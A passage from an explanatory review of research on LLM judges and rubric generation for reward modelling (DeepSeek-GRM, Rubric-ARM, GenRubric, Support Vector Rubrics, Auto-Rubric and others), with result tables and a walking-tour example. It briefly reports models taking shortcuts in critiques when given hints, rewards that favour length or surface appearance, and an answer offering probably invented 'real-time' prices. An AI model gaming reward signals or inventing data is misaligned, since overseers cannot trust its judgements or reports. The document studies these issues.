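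In *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote five rubrics for each pair of answers, and GPT-5 rated each rubric as a whole from 1 to 5. The comparison used 300 pairs selected to have at least one highly rated rubric and one poorly rated one. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0 per cent of the time without a rubric, 62.4 per cent with a random one, 74.7 per cent with highly rated ones and 49.3 per cent with poorly rated ones. GPT-5 could therefore tell which rubrics would help. However, it was told to consider how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and someone choosing criteria for new answers would not know which answer was preferred.

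Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a judge to work without that information. Before each verdict, it labels the rubric helpful or misleading, and it ignores any it labels misleading. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, this judge was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a judge that always used the rubric. The DeepSeek researchers had already trained a second model to filter out poor principles and critiques.

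Recognising bad rubrics does not explain all of the new judge's improvement. Ignoring every poor rubric would only have brought the older judge back to about 61 per cent, so the new one was probably better at judging answers too. It sees both answers before it assesses the rubric, so it may call a rubric misleading because the rubric favours the answer it already rates lower. In that case, it is recognising the better answer rather than the better criteria. A version based on a weaker model, Tulu3-8B, did slightly worse than the older judge when most rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones.

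A training experiment provides a purer test of recognition. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write rubrics for long research reports. In one version, the reward was a rating from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which saw only the request and the rubric and considered the rubric's logic, coverage and relevance. A judge using rubrics from Qwen3-14B before this training preferred the same report as human experts in 56.1 per cent of pairs. Training on the larger model's ratings raised this to 61.0 per cent, and training on the experts' preferences raised it to 64.6 per cent. The order was the same for a second model. The ratings therefore seem to contain information about which rubrics are good, though less than human preferences do. There were only about 565 test pairs, so each figure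 is uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way.

The least encouraging results concern long lists. Karkehabadi and colleagues also tried two selectors based on a language model, one that judged each criterion in the pool separately and one that picked a representative from each group of similar criteria. Both lowered the F1 score by 9.8 points compared with keeping the whole pool, because they threw out useful but unusual criteria. Discarding the 30 per cent of criteria with the fewest near-copies raised it by 6.6 points. When Tkachenko and colleagues asked models to remove duplicates, the models either deleted distinct criteria or left the duplicates in. The researchers conclude that models cannot properly judge their own rubrics, but removing duplicates is only a small part of judging a rubric.

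Karkehabadi and colleagues do not report the instructions for their two selectors or how many criteria each one removed, so poor instructions could be to blame. Neither selector had to read the whole list and choose 60 criteria that work well together, as a person shortening a rubric would. A model that judges criteria one at a time cannot detect that it has kept four checks for historical accuracy and dropped the only one for rest breaks.

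## Can a model learn to write principles by being rewarded for correct verdicts?

Selecting from a list of criteria cannot supply one that the model never wrote. Training might, by making the model more likely to write useful criteria. Training needs a reward, but there is no simple test of whether a principle is good. The DeepSeek researchers therefore rewarded correct verdicts, which are easier to check. Their model writes principles, uses them to score some answers, and receives a reward if the best answer gets the highest score. They named the method Self-Principled Critique Tuning and the resulting models DeepSeek-GRM (generative reward model).

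The method produced a better judge, and the principles that judge wrote also improved another model's judgments. However, a principle can lead to the right verdict without describing what the task requires, and in later experiments, rewarding a model for correct verdicts made its criteria less like those of experts.

### The experiment behind the method

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help a judge. They used two sets of preference pairs: Chat Hard, which contains difficult conversations, and IFEval, which contains requests with precise instructions. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers with them four times for each pair. The researchers kept the principles that led to the right verdict. They then tested GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, with different principles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

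| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o did slightly worse with its own principles than with none. Gemma gained almost 5 points on Chat Hard from its own principles, but nothing on IFEval. The filtered principles helped both judges on both sets.

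The filter used the labels of the same pairs on which the researchers then tested the judges, which gave it an unfair advantage. A principle such as "covers at least ten sights" would pass the filter whenever the longer tour was the better one. Even with this help, GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard rose by only 1.7 points, so most of its mistakes remained. The experiment shows that changing the principles can change verdicts, which gave the researchers a reason to train a model to write better principles.

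### Learning from correct verdicts

DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles and its critique in a single output. Its prompt already contains four general criteria written by people: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. For each, the prompt explains what deserves 9 or 10 points, what deserves 6 to 8, and so on. The model has to work out for itself which criteria to add for the particular request, and it gives each a weight. It then analyses the answers and scores each from 1 to 10.

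Training began with examples from an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which judged each set of answers three times. The researchers threw out every output with a wrong verdict, and counted a tie for first place as wrong. They also dropped the requests on which all three verdicts were right, because these were too easy to teach much.

The model rarely got some of the harder requests right, so the researchers also collected outputs with a hint that gave it the best answer before it began. With the hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The training examples included 186,000 of these sampled judgements, with and without hints, and more than a million general instruction-following examples.

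In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote new outputs and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same input, and Liu and colleagues used four.

### How credit reaches a principle

GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage", which determines whether training makes that output more or less likely:

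advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model compares the level walking tour with the tour that climbs to the castle, and the label says that the level tour is better. The four outputs might look like this:

| Output | Main principles | Level tour | Castle tour | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rest breaks, accessible route | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.58 |
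| B | Clarity, opening times | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C | Friendly tone, historical detail | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.58 |
| D | Rest breaks, accessible route | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1.73 |

The average reward is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87 = 0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of (−1 − 0.5) / 0.87 = −1.73.

Output D contains the same good principles as output A, but the model overlooked the climb when it read the castle itinerary and reached the wrong verdict. The reward depends only on the verdict, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every word of an output, so it penalises the good principles along with the careless reading. The principles about clarity and friendly tone missed the point of the request, but they get credit because the verdicts happened to be right.

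Over many pairs, such accidents can average out. If outputs that mention rest breaks are right 80 per cent of the time, their average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If other outputs are right 60 per cent of the time, theirs is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so training gradually favours outputs that mention rest breaks. But training favours any principle that tends to accompany correct verdicts, whatever the reason. If the preferred answers in the training data are usually the longer ones, a principle that rewards detail will earn a high reward even where nobody needs the detail.

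The model learns nothing from a group in which every verdict is right, because no reward differs from the average. This is another reason to remove easy pairs, which the researchers did before this stage too. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. When the penalty was too small, the model's judgement tended to collapse on some kinds of task, such as ordinary chat.

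### Voting with many sets of principles

DeepSeek-GRM can produce different principles and scores each time it runs on the same answers, so Liu and colleagues ran it up to 32 times and added up the scores. They expected many sets of principles to cover more perspectives on the answers than a single set would.

In one of the paper's examples, the model compared two programs for calculating a sequence of numbers, only one of which was correct. It scored them 8 to 8 on its first run, then 9 to 5 and 10 to 7 in favour of the correct one. Voting added these scores to give 27 to 20. The three sets of principles hardly differed. All gave 40 per cent of the weight to calculating the sequence correctly, and the last two were almost identical. The first run produced a tie because the model wrongly found an error in the correct program. In this case, voting corrected a mistake in applying the principles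 rather than adding a new perspective.

The researchers also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict from the principles and critique whether a verdict was correct. Only the half of the outputs that it rated highest were counted in the vote. In the programming example, it gave the tied output −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Like the main model, it was trained on whether verdicts were correct, so it rates each judgement as a whole and can reject good principles that come with a bad critique.

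### Results

The main version of DeepSeek-GRM has 27 billion parameters and is based on Gemma-2-27B. The table shows its average score in per cent on four sets of reward-model tests. Where no number of votes appears, the model gave a single verdict.

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples only | 68.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.9 |
| Same, without writing principles | 67.5 |
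| Same, with principles and 32 votes | 71.0 |
| Same, with 32 votes and the meta reward model | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 71.3 |

Having the model write principles raised its score by 2.4 points. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points to the fine-tuned model and 2.6 points to a version that had not learned from the sampled judgements. In the fine-tuning stage, leaving out the examples without hints lowered the score by 1.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the hinted ones.

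Reinforcement learning helped most when the model voted. It raised the score from 67.8 to 67.9 per cent with one randomly sampled output, and from 69.3 to 70.6 per cent with eight votes. It is doubtful that varied principles explain the benefit of voting, because voting also helped the version without principles. Compared with a single verdict without random sampling, eight votes added 0.5 points for that version and 0.7 for the model with principles.

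Voting also partly made up for the model's smaller size. On RewardBench, one of the four sets, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 per cent with 32 votes. A 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 per cent with one verdict, though it had gone through only the fine-tuning stage.

Principles helped less where the judge lacked knowledge. On questions with checkable answers, DeepSeek-GRM was right 59.8 per cent of the time, and 91.6 per cent when it received the correct answer. Liu and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark. The principles were correct in most cases, although their weights sometimes caused the error. More often, the model erred because the answers were too complex for it or required expert knowledge.

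In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a wide range of principles helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, Mix-GRM, again rewarding only correct verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, teaching it to combine many principles raised accuracy on matters of preference by 1.1 points compared with ordinary critiques, but lowered it by 2.0 points on questions with a correct answer. Teaching it to solve the problem first had the opposite effects. After reinforcement learning, the two versions did equally well on matters of preference, but the one that solved problems first was still better on questions with a correct answer. A judge that had learned both approaches did best, partly because the rewards led it to use each where it worked.

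In the same study, a smaller, 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM averaged 65.2 per cent on five benchmarks, and Mix-GRM averaged 79.4 per cent. The two started from different models, so the difference is only weak evidence about the training methods.

### Better principles or better use of them?

A judge can improve by learning to apply principles more accurately, even if it doesn't write better ones. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained only this ability. A person gives the judge a principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and the judge ranks several answers by it.

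The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for a new test, RABench. Four strong models ranked answers by each principle, and their consensus served as the correct ranking. For RABench, two people also checked each ranking. The researchers then trained the judge, based on Qwen3-8B, using GRPO with a reward that depended mostly on how closely the judge's scores and ranking matched the consensus.

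Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RABench from 71.3 per cent to 81.9 per cent, almost as high as GPT-4.1's 82.5. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4 per cent. This lower score is unsurprising, because the right ranking in RABench depends on the principle, and a judge cannot follow a principle it has not seen, such as a preference for short answers. The gain of more than 10 points is more informative, because it came from training the model to apply principles it had not written.

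DeepSeek-GRM's higher scores could therefore come partly from applying principles better. To test its principles separately, Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o, which had received none of this training. GPT-4o scored 75.9 per cent on Chat Hard and 55.6 per cent on IFEval with its own principles, 77.8 and 57.5 per cent with principles the researchers had filtered using the labels, and 78.1 and 58.3 per cent with DeepSeek-GRM's. GPT-4o was the same in every condition, so the principles must have made the difference, and DeepSeek-GRM's did slightly better than the filtered ones.

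Yu and colleagues raise a different objection to DeepSeek's method. People with different needs can reasonably rank the same answers differently. A customer-service department may want short replies while a research group wants detail, so no single set of principles suits both. Rewarding a model for matching one label per pair of answers teaches it the preferences behind those labels. A judge can adapt to different needs if it takes its principles from the user, but the user then has to write those principles.

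### A standard or a verdict?

A more serious weakness of the transfer test is that DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles after seeing the answers, so the principles can reveal which answer it rated higher. If it gives "includes benches" a weight of 50 per cent, GPT-4o will probably choose the level tour too, even if the principle is useless for judging any other pair of tours.

The scores are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it. On Chat Hard, DeepSeek-GRM scored 78.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored almost the same when given DeepSeek-GRM's principles. Two judges can have equal scores and still disagree on many pairs, so it would help to know how often GPT-4o repeated DeepSeek-GRM's mistakes. A better test would apply the principles to new answers to the same prompts, where they should still work only if they state a real standard rather than encode the verdict on the original answers.

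One published example suggests that the answers being judged shape the principles. A user had asked for an analysis of cheap cryptocurrencies with live prices, and then complained that the prices were wrong. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six criteria, one of which gave 20 per cent of the weight to guidance on how to do such an analysis. The user hadn't asked for guidance, but one of the two answers consisted mostly of it, and the model preferred that answer by 7 to 5.

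Liu and colleagues count this verdict as a failure because the other answer is labelled as better. That answer gave a new list of "real-time" prices, which were probably invented. The model preferred the guide, whose writer admitted having no access to live prices. A model rewarded for correct verdicts can only learn principles as good as the labels. If this pair had been in the training data, the model would have received −1 for preferring the more honest answer.

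### Rewarding a writer that has not seen the answers

One remedy is to make the model write its criteria from the prompt alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Rubric-ARM, a system made up of a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B. The two models are first trained to imitate model-written rubrics and judgements, and then trained alternately with reinforcement learning.

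The judge is trained first, while the writer stays fixed. It is rewarded for each correct verdict and also for addressing every criterion. Then the writer is trained while the judge stays fixed. For each prompt, the writer produces a rubric, the judge uses it to compare two answers, and the writer receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The writer is never shown the label or the answers.

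The judge has to learn first, because an unreliable judge will reject good rubrics and reward bad ones. When Xu and colleagues trained the writer first, the system's average accuracy fell from 74.8 to 72.4 per cent. They also give a mathematical argument for training the judge first. Under an assumption about the relative size of the updates to the two models, they prove that the writer's learning signal is noisier than the judge's. Both signals vary because a verdict under a given rubric may be right or wrong by chance, but the writer's also varies because each new rubric changes the chance of a correct verdict.

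Without training, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 58.9 per cent when it wrote rubrics and judged with them. An existing system that had learned only by imitation scored 70.1 per cent, and Rubric-ARM scored 74.8. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining 4.7 points come from training both the writer and the judge, so the comparison does not show how much of that gain came from better rubrics.

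Half of the ten scores in this average come from tests of following explicit instructions, where a rubric can largely restate the prompt. In one published example, the user describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent, both physically and psychologically. One answer discusses armed conflict without mentioning thumb wars. Rubric-ARM's first two criteria require the answer to be about thumb wars and to address both kinds of violence. These criteria are enough to choose correctly, which other judges failed to do, but both requirements were in the question. The other four criteria, such as logical reasoning and a respectful tone, would suit almost any prompt. On a test of creative and practical writing, where more of the standard is unstated, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 per cent and the imitation-only system 60.3.

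Sun and colleagues tested the published Rubric-ARM models on the hard pairs in RubricBench and measured an accuracy of 48.6 per cent, about the same as guessing. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reached only 52.0 per cent with Rubric-ARM's rubrics, which was worse than it had done with its own rubrics or with none. On the safety pairs, its accuracy with Rubric-ARM's rubrics was just 25 per cent.

A possible explanation is that the writer learned from ordinary preference pairs, in which the better answer often looks better too. Criteria that favour a good appearance earn high rewards on such pairs but fail on pairs that researchers selected because appearances mislead. The problem also appears outside RubricBench. *RubricArmor* (2026) compared several ways of writing rubrics on nine test sets. Models trained to write rubrics did well on Chat Hard, but their average accuracy was lower than that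 of a model that was simply asked for one. They were weakest on mathematics and safety, which suggests they had learned what matters in the kinds of task they trained on.

### More accurate verdicts, less expert rubrics

Liu and Wang trained the rubric writer but kept the judge fixed, so the better verdicts must have come from the rubrics. As the verdicts improved, the rubrics grew less like those of experts.

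The writer saw only the prompt, but the answers still influenced what it learned, because its reward depended on whether its rubric separated two particular answers. It earned nothing extra for a criterion that both answers met, even one an expert would include.

The comparison with expert rubrics in *GenRubric* supports the same conclusion. Answer rankings based on Rubric-ARM's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.244 with those based on the experts' rubrics, compared with 0.261 for the imitation-only system. The difference is small and may be due to length, since Rubric-ARM's rubrics were about a quarter shorter and a short rubric is more likely to give several answers the same score.

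One can also check whether a rubric contains a useful standard by using it to write an answer. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer through competition with another model, tests this by placing the rubric before a health question and having a model answer. A criterion that merely separates two existing answers would be of little help in writing a new one.

### Rewards from other rubrics

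*GenRubric* uses no preference labels and instead rewards a rubric if an answer written to satisfy it also scores well on other rubrics for the same prompt. The idea is that each rubric captures part of what the task requires, so an answer that satisfies a good one should satisfy the others too.

The writer first imitates about 207,000 model-written rubrics. Then it writes eight rubrics for each prompt. A fixed model writes one answer to fit each rubric, and checks every answer against all eight. The main reward for a rubric is the average score of its answer:

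reward = (score under rubric 1 + … + score under rubric m) / m

Each score is the share of available points the answer earns after deductions for faults, and m is the number of valid rubrics.

Suppose there are three rubrics for the walking tour. The first lists rest breaks, a level route and historical interest, the second lists historical interest and opening times, and the third lists rest breaks and opening times. If each tour satisfies only the criteria in the rubric it was written for, the tour for the first rubric scores 3/3, 1/2 and 1/2 on the three rubrics, an average of 0.67. The other two tours each average 0.61. The broadest rubric therefore earns the highest reward without the use of any labels.

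*GenRubric* also uses smaller rewards to encourage rubrics and individual criteria that distinguish between the answers, and a penalty to discourage criteria that pass and fail exactly the same answers as each other. Unlike DeepSeek's method, it gives each criterion separate credit, so training can favour a useful check over a redundant one in the same rubric.

The table shows how closely rankings based on several writers' rubrics agreed with the experts' rankings. A token is a word or part of a word.

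| Rubric writer | Rank correlation | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 0.206 | 232 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 0.244 | 144 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.434 | 647 |
| GenRubric, 4B | 0.427 | 1,199 |
| GenRubric, 8B | 0.453 | 1,253 |
| GenRubric, 14B | 0.457 | 1,266 |

The 8B version agreed with the experts slightly more than GPT-5.2 did, and much more than Qwen3-8B. But its rubrics were nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2's and more than five times as long as Qwen3-8B's. The main reward favours length, since an answer that covers more points will usually satisfy more of the other rubrics. A longer rubric can also separate answers that a short one would leave tied. Part of the improvement could come from the extra length, and part from the rubrics that the writer imitated at the start.

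The method also depends on the writer's own idea of the task. If all eight rubrics leave out rest breaks, no tour loses points for having none. If only one includes them, seven of the eight scores that make up that rubric's main reward don't count the improvement, so the writer has little incentive to include them again.

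## Can criteria be learned from human examples and from pairs of better and worse answers?

A model learns little from a label that only rewards or penalises its verdict. It can learn more by reading both answers and working out why people preferred one. Several research groups have collected criteria this way, and others have taught models with rubrics that experts wrote. On RubricBench, the best of these methods brought a judge to 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.1 per cent for human rubrics. But the judge took its criteria from a stored list, which a model had drawn up from about 35,000 labelled pairs, rather than writing new ones for each request.

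### Describing a good answer or separating two answers

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-written rubrics to the question the model is trying to answer. A model asked what makes a good walking tour lists qualities such as clarity, which the castle tour and the level tour share. If it is instead asked what the level tour has that the castle tour lacks, it will almost certainly mention the benches.

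A criterion can also concern the right subject and still fail to separate better answers from worse ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared several rubric writers on questions in financial research. On all three benchmarks, one of them, Qworld, covered more of the experts' subjects than FinAutoRubric's own method, but its scoring agreed least with the experts'. The coverage measure ignored expected values, which can decide the verdict. For example, an answer with the wrong revenue figure passes the criterion "states the company's revenue" but fails one that includes the correct figure.

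Sun and colleagues tested their diagnosis by building their system, Support Vector Rubrics, in two ways. When the model that proposed the criteria had to identify what separated two answers, the system reached its 82.8 per cent on RubricBench. When the model had to describe what makes a good response, accuracy fell to 73.5 per cent. The choice of question matters, but even the lower figure is far above the 59.0 per cent that the same judge achieved with criteria it wrote for each prompt, so much of the improvement must come from other parts of the system.

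### How Support Vector Rubrics works

The name refers to the support vector machine, an older machine-learning method that draws a boundary between two groups of data points. The points nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. Sun and colleagues similarly want to derive the criteria from the pairs of answers that are hardest to tell apart.

The system starts with HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. For each pair, GPT-OSS-120B receives the prompt, both answers and the human preference, then proposes two to six specific criteria that the preferred answer meets better. The system merges near-duplicates and stores the resulting 1,024 criteria in a shared bank.

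A judge then compares the two answers on each criterion. It says whether each answer passes and which of the two is better on that point. The system turns this into a number:

z = (1 if answer a passes, otherwise 0) − (1 if answer b passes, otherwise 0) ± 0.25

The last term is +0.25 if a is better on the criterion and −0.25 if b is. Therefore z runs from −1.25 to 1.25, and a positive value favours a.

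Most criteria in the bank have nothing to do with any particular prompt. A small neural network, the selector, reads only the prompt and gives each criterion a relevance α. These values add up to 1, and most of them are exactly zero. Each criterion also has a learned weight w, which is the same for every prompt. The margin between the answers is

F = α₁·w₁·z₁ + α₂·w₂·z₂ + … + αₘ·wₘ·zₘ

The system chooses answer a if F is positive and b if it is negative. Suppose a is the level walking tour, b is the castle tour, and the selector has picked three criteria:

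| Criterion | Judge's finding | z | α | w | α·w·z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes regular rest breaks | Only a passes, and a is better | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.250 |
| Explains the history of each sight | Both pass, but b is better | −0.25 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.075 |
| Uses headings for each stop | Only b passes, and b is better | −1.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The margin is 1.250 − 0.075 − 0.125 = 1.05, so the level tour wins. If all three criteria counted equally, the sum would be 1.25 − 0.25 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the castle tour would win because of its headings.

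Training adjusts the selector and the weights so that preferred answers get positive margins. It also discourages the selector from choosing several similar criteria at once. Some pairs still have a negative margin or a positive one of at most 0.2. The system looks for new criteria in these "support pairs".

It makes the task harder still by having GPT-OSS-120B write another answer to the same prompt, one that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred answer in some important way. For the walking tour, this "hard negative" might keep the benches but put the only café at the top of a staircase. The system then picks the worse answer it comes closest to preferring and looks for what separates it from the preferred answer. The staircase could lead to a criterion about step-free access, which the original pair would not have suggested.

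After each round of fitting, the system prunes the bank. It keeps criteria that have a high weight, that the selector uses often, or that matter for the current support pairs, and then removes near-duplicates. After three rounds, Sun and colleagues freeze the bank, the selector and the weights. For a new prompt, the system retrieves six criteria before the judge sees any answers.

### Results on RubricBench

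The table shows what happened to accuracy, in per cent, when Sun and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82.8 |
| Equal weights for the selected criteria | 64.3 |
| Criteria that describe a good response | 73.5 |
| New criteria from all pairs, not just the hard ones | 77.6 |
| No specially written hard negatives | 79.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 79.7 |
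| No penalty for choosing similar criteria | 81.1 |

Using equal weights lowered the system's performance by 18.5 points, twice as much as switching from separating answers to describing a good one. That left the system only about 5 points ahead of the judge's own criteria.

Another test helps explain why. When the judge used only the top-ranked criterion for each prompt, it was right 81.5 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a single point often decides hard pairs. Several less relevant criteria can outweigh that point if all criteria count equally, as in the walking-tour example. Much of the system's success therefore seems to come from identifying the most important criterion.

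The bank also worked for judges that weren't used to build it. With the same criteria and weights, four other models scored between 77.4 per cent (GPT-OSS-20B) and 82.4 per cent (Qwen3.5-397B). All five judges together averaged 80.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent when they wrote their own criteria.

The bank and the human rubrics nearly tied overall but led to different verdicts on 26.8 per cent of the pairs. The gap was widest on safety, where the judge scored 92.5 per cent with human rubrics and 83.8 per cent with the bank. Only 33 of the bank's criteria concern safety, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the small number of refusals in HelpSteer3.

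The pairs that only the human rubrics got right show what else the bank lacks. One user asked for a polished version of a personal statement in Chinese. Using the bank, the judge preferred a neat list of suggestions to the rewritten statement, because the bank had no criterion for whether an answer does what the user asked. Another user pasted in 29 numbers without explanation. The judge preferred an answer that asked what they were when it used the human rubric, but one that confidently calculated something when it used the bank. In programming, 118 of the bank's 159 criteria are about format, so the judge can prefer code that doesn't work because it is tidier.

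### Retrieving criteria instead of writing them

Support Vector Rubrics nearly closes the rubric gap on this benchmark, but it does not show that a model can write good criteria from a prompt. A language model wrote the criteria in the bank when it was shown two answers and told which one people preferred. For a new prompt, the system only chooses among these criteria. The selector is a small network rather than a language model. Its input is the words and two-word phrases that occur in the prompt, and it has fewer than 1.5 million parameters, including the weights.

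Stored criteria cover only what came up in training. If no pair in HelpSteer3 involved tired walkers, the bank will have nothing about rest breaks. Some stored criteria fit only the prompt they came from. One of the most heavily weighted requires an answer to calculate the probability of "exactly 2 shots" with a particular formula.

It is also unclear why general criteria work so well on such varied requests. Programming, science and mathematics make up nearly half of RubricBench, but Sun and colleagues report that only 34 of the selector's 45,693 choices on the benchmark were criteria for these subjects. (The total is also puzzling, because it comes to about 40 choices per pair and the system retrieves six.) If the count is right, the judge decided programming questions almost entirely with criteria from the other categories, and was still correct 83.4 per cent of the time. This fits poorly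 with the idea that hard pairs need criteria tailored to the request.

One possible explanation is that the training data resembles the test. Zhang and colleagues took some of RubricBench's pairs from HelpSteer3, the same collection that supplied the bank. Sun and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a test, which was 4.86 per cent of the data, so the system could not memorise test questions. But the remaining examples may share broader patterns with the test pairs, such as what the annotators tended to value or how the worse answers tended to go wrong, and the learned weights could reflect those patterns. A bank built from unrelated preferences would test the method better.

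On more ordinary pairs, the benefit almost disappears. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2 per cent with the bank and 87.0 per cent with no rubric. The bank raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5 to 81.9 per cent but lowered it on the two safety tests by 8.6 and 10.9 points. If precise instructions were left out, the average would be about a point lower with the bank than without it. The bank does at least avoid the loss of accuracy caused by self-written criteria.

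### Training a model to write from the prompt

A model can also learn from labelled pairs how to write new criteria. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each prompt together with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model wrote "hard rules" for the prompt's explicit requirements and "principles" for unstated qualities that set the preferred answer apart. It then judged the same answers with this rubric, and the researchers discarded rubrics that led to the wrong verdict. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to write the remaining rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them.

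The untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7 per cent on ten sets of answer pairs when it wrote rubrics and judged with them. The trained rubric writer and judge, which learned only by imitation, averaged 70.1 per cent. Rubric-ARM later improved on this system with reinforcement learning. Since the judge was trained as well, we can't tell how much of the 12.4-point gain came from better rubrics.

In one published example, a user wants a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. A model trained to write criteria produces three hard rules that restate the request and five principles, such as a consistent tone and original expressions. The paragraph limit decides the verdict. The principles would suit almost any description, even though the model had learned from criteria meant to tell answers apart. When it can't see the answers, the model may describe quality in general.

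Some of the labels also don't reflect human preferences. For the science and medicine questions, existing reward models picked the best and worst answers, so the criteria may explain what those models score highly.

*CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar method, but first has a model write a profile of each answer. A teacher model then writes criteria that explain the difference between the two profiles. The criteria go into the training data only if applying them reproduces the labelled preference.

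### One list for every prompt

Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), needed only 70 labelled pairs and no model training. A language model proposes criteria that explain why one answer in a pair is better, and a judge then applies them to that pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.

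The next step reduces the collected criteria to a core set. The method turns each criterion into an embedding and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the set's variety. It stops when further criteria mostly repeat those already in the set, which happened after 70 pairs and about 60 criteria. A model groups these criteria under five headings, and the judge uses the same list for every prompt.

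This list raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.4 to 80.9 per cent. Showing the model five labelled pairs as examples instead, without extracting any criteria, lowered its accuracy from 74.4 to 72.6 per cent.

In tests with the larger Qwen3-32B, each stage contributed to the 82.3 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.8 per cent when the criteria were written in one attempt, and to 79.1 per cent when the core set was chosen at random. Revising the criteria without checking them against the label gave 82.0 per cent, so the check added little on this benchmark. It raised accuracy more on RM-Bench, from 85.8 to 88.1 per cent.

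The list's advantage over general advice written by people is less clear. With a judging prompt that researchers wrote by hand for another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Qwen3-32B scored 83.2 per cent on RewardBench 2, slightly more than with the learned list. The list did better on average over four benchmarks, scoring 86.3 per cent compared with 82.9. For Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, the list added only 0.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.5 points on average.

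These results complicate the case against descriptive criteria. A fixed list has to be fairly general, and the one from Xie and colleagues includes clarity and conciseness. Such criteria can evidently help on ordinary pairs if someone has checked that they distinguish better answers from worse ones. But the list is more like a set of principles than a rubric, so the judge still has to work out specific requirements, such as elderly visitors needing to sit down.

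### Criteria from sample answers without labels

A model may not need preference labels to write criteria if it can compare enough answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). The rubric writer is given the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the answers that the judge will compare.

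If more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and has the writer split it into finer ones. "Suits elderly visitors" might become separate checks for rest breaks, level ground and toilets. The method drops any new criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a strong model's or repeats an existing criterion. Splitting stops once the method has rejected more than 15 proposals.

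Shen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for avoiding overlap. They prove an upper limit on the judge's chance of error that falls as the following ratio rises:

(combined tendency of the criteria to favour the better answer)² / variance of their combined errors

If m criteria are equally reliable and count equally, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the ratio is m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large as for one criterion. Ten criteria make it ten times as large if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as large if the correlation is 0.5, which is less than two independent criteria would achieve. RRD therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to pass and fail the same answers. The proof assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average, which a check for at least ten sights might not do.

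The table shows two judges' accuracy in per cent. JudgeBench contains difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. PPE contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
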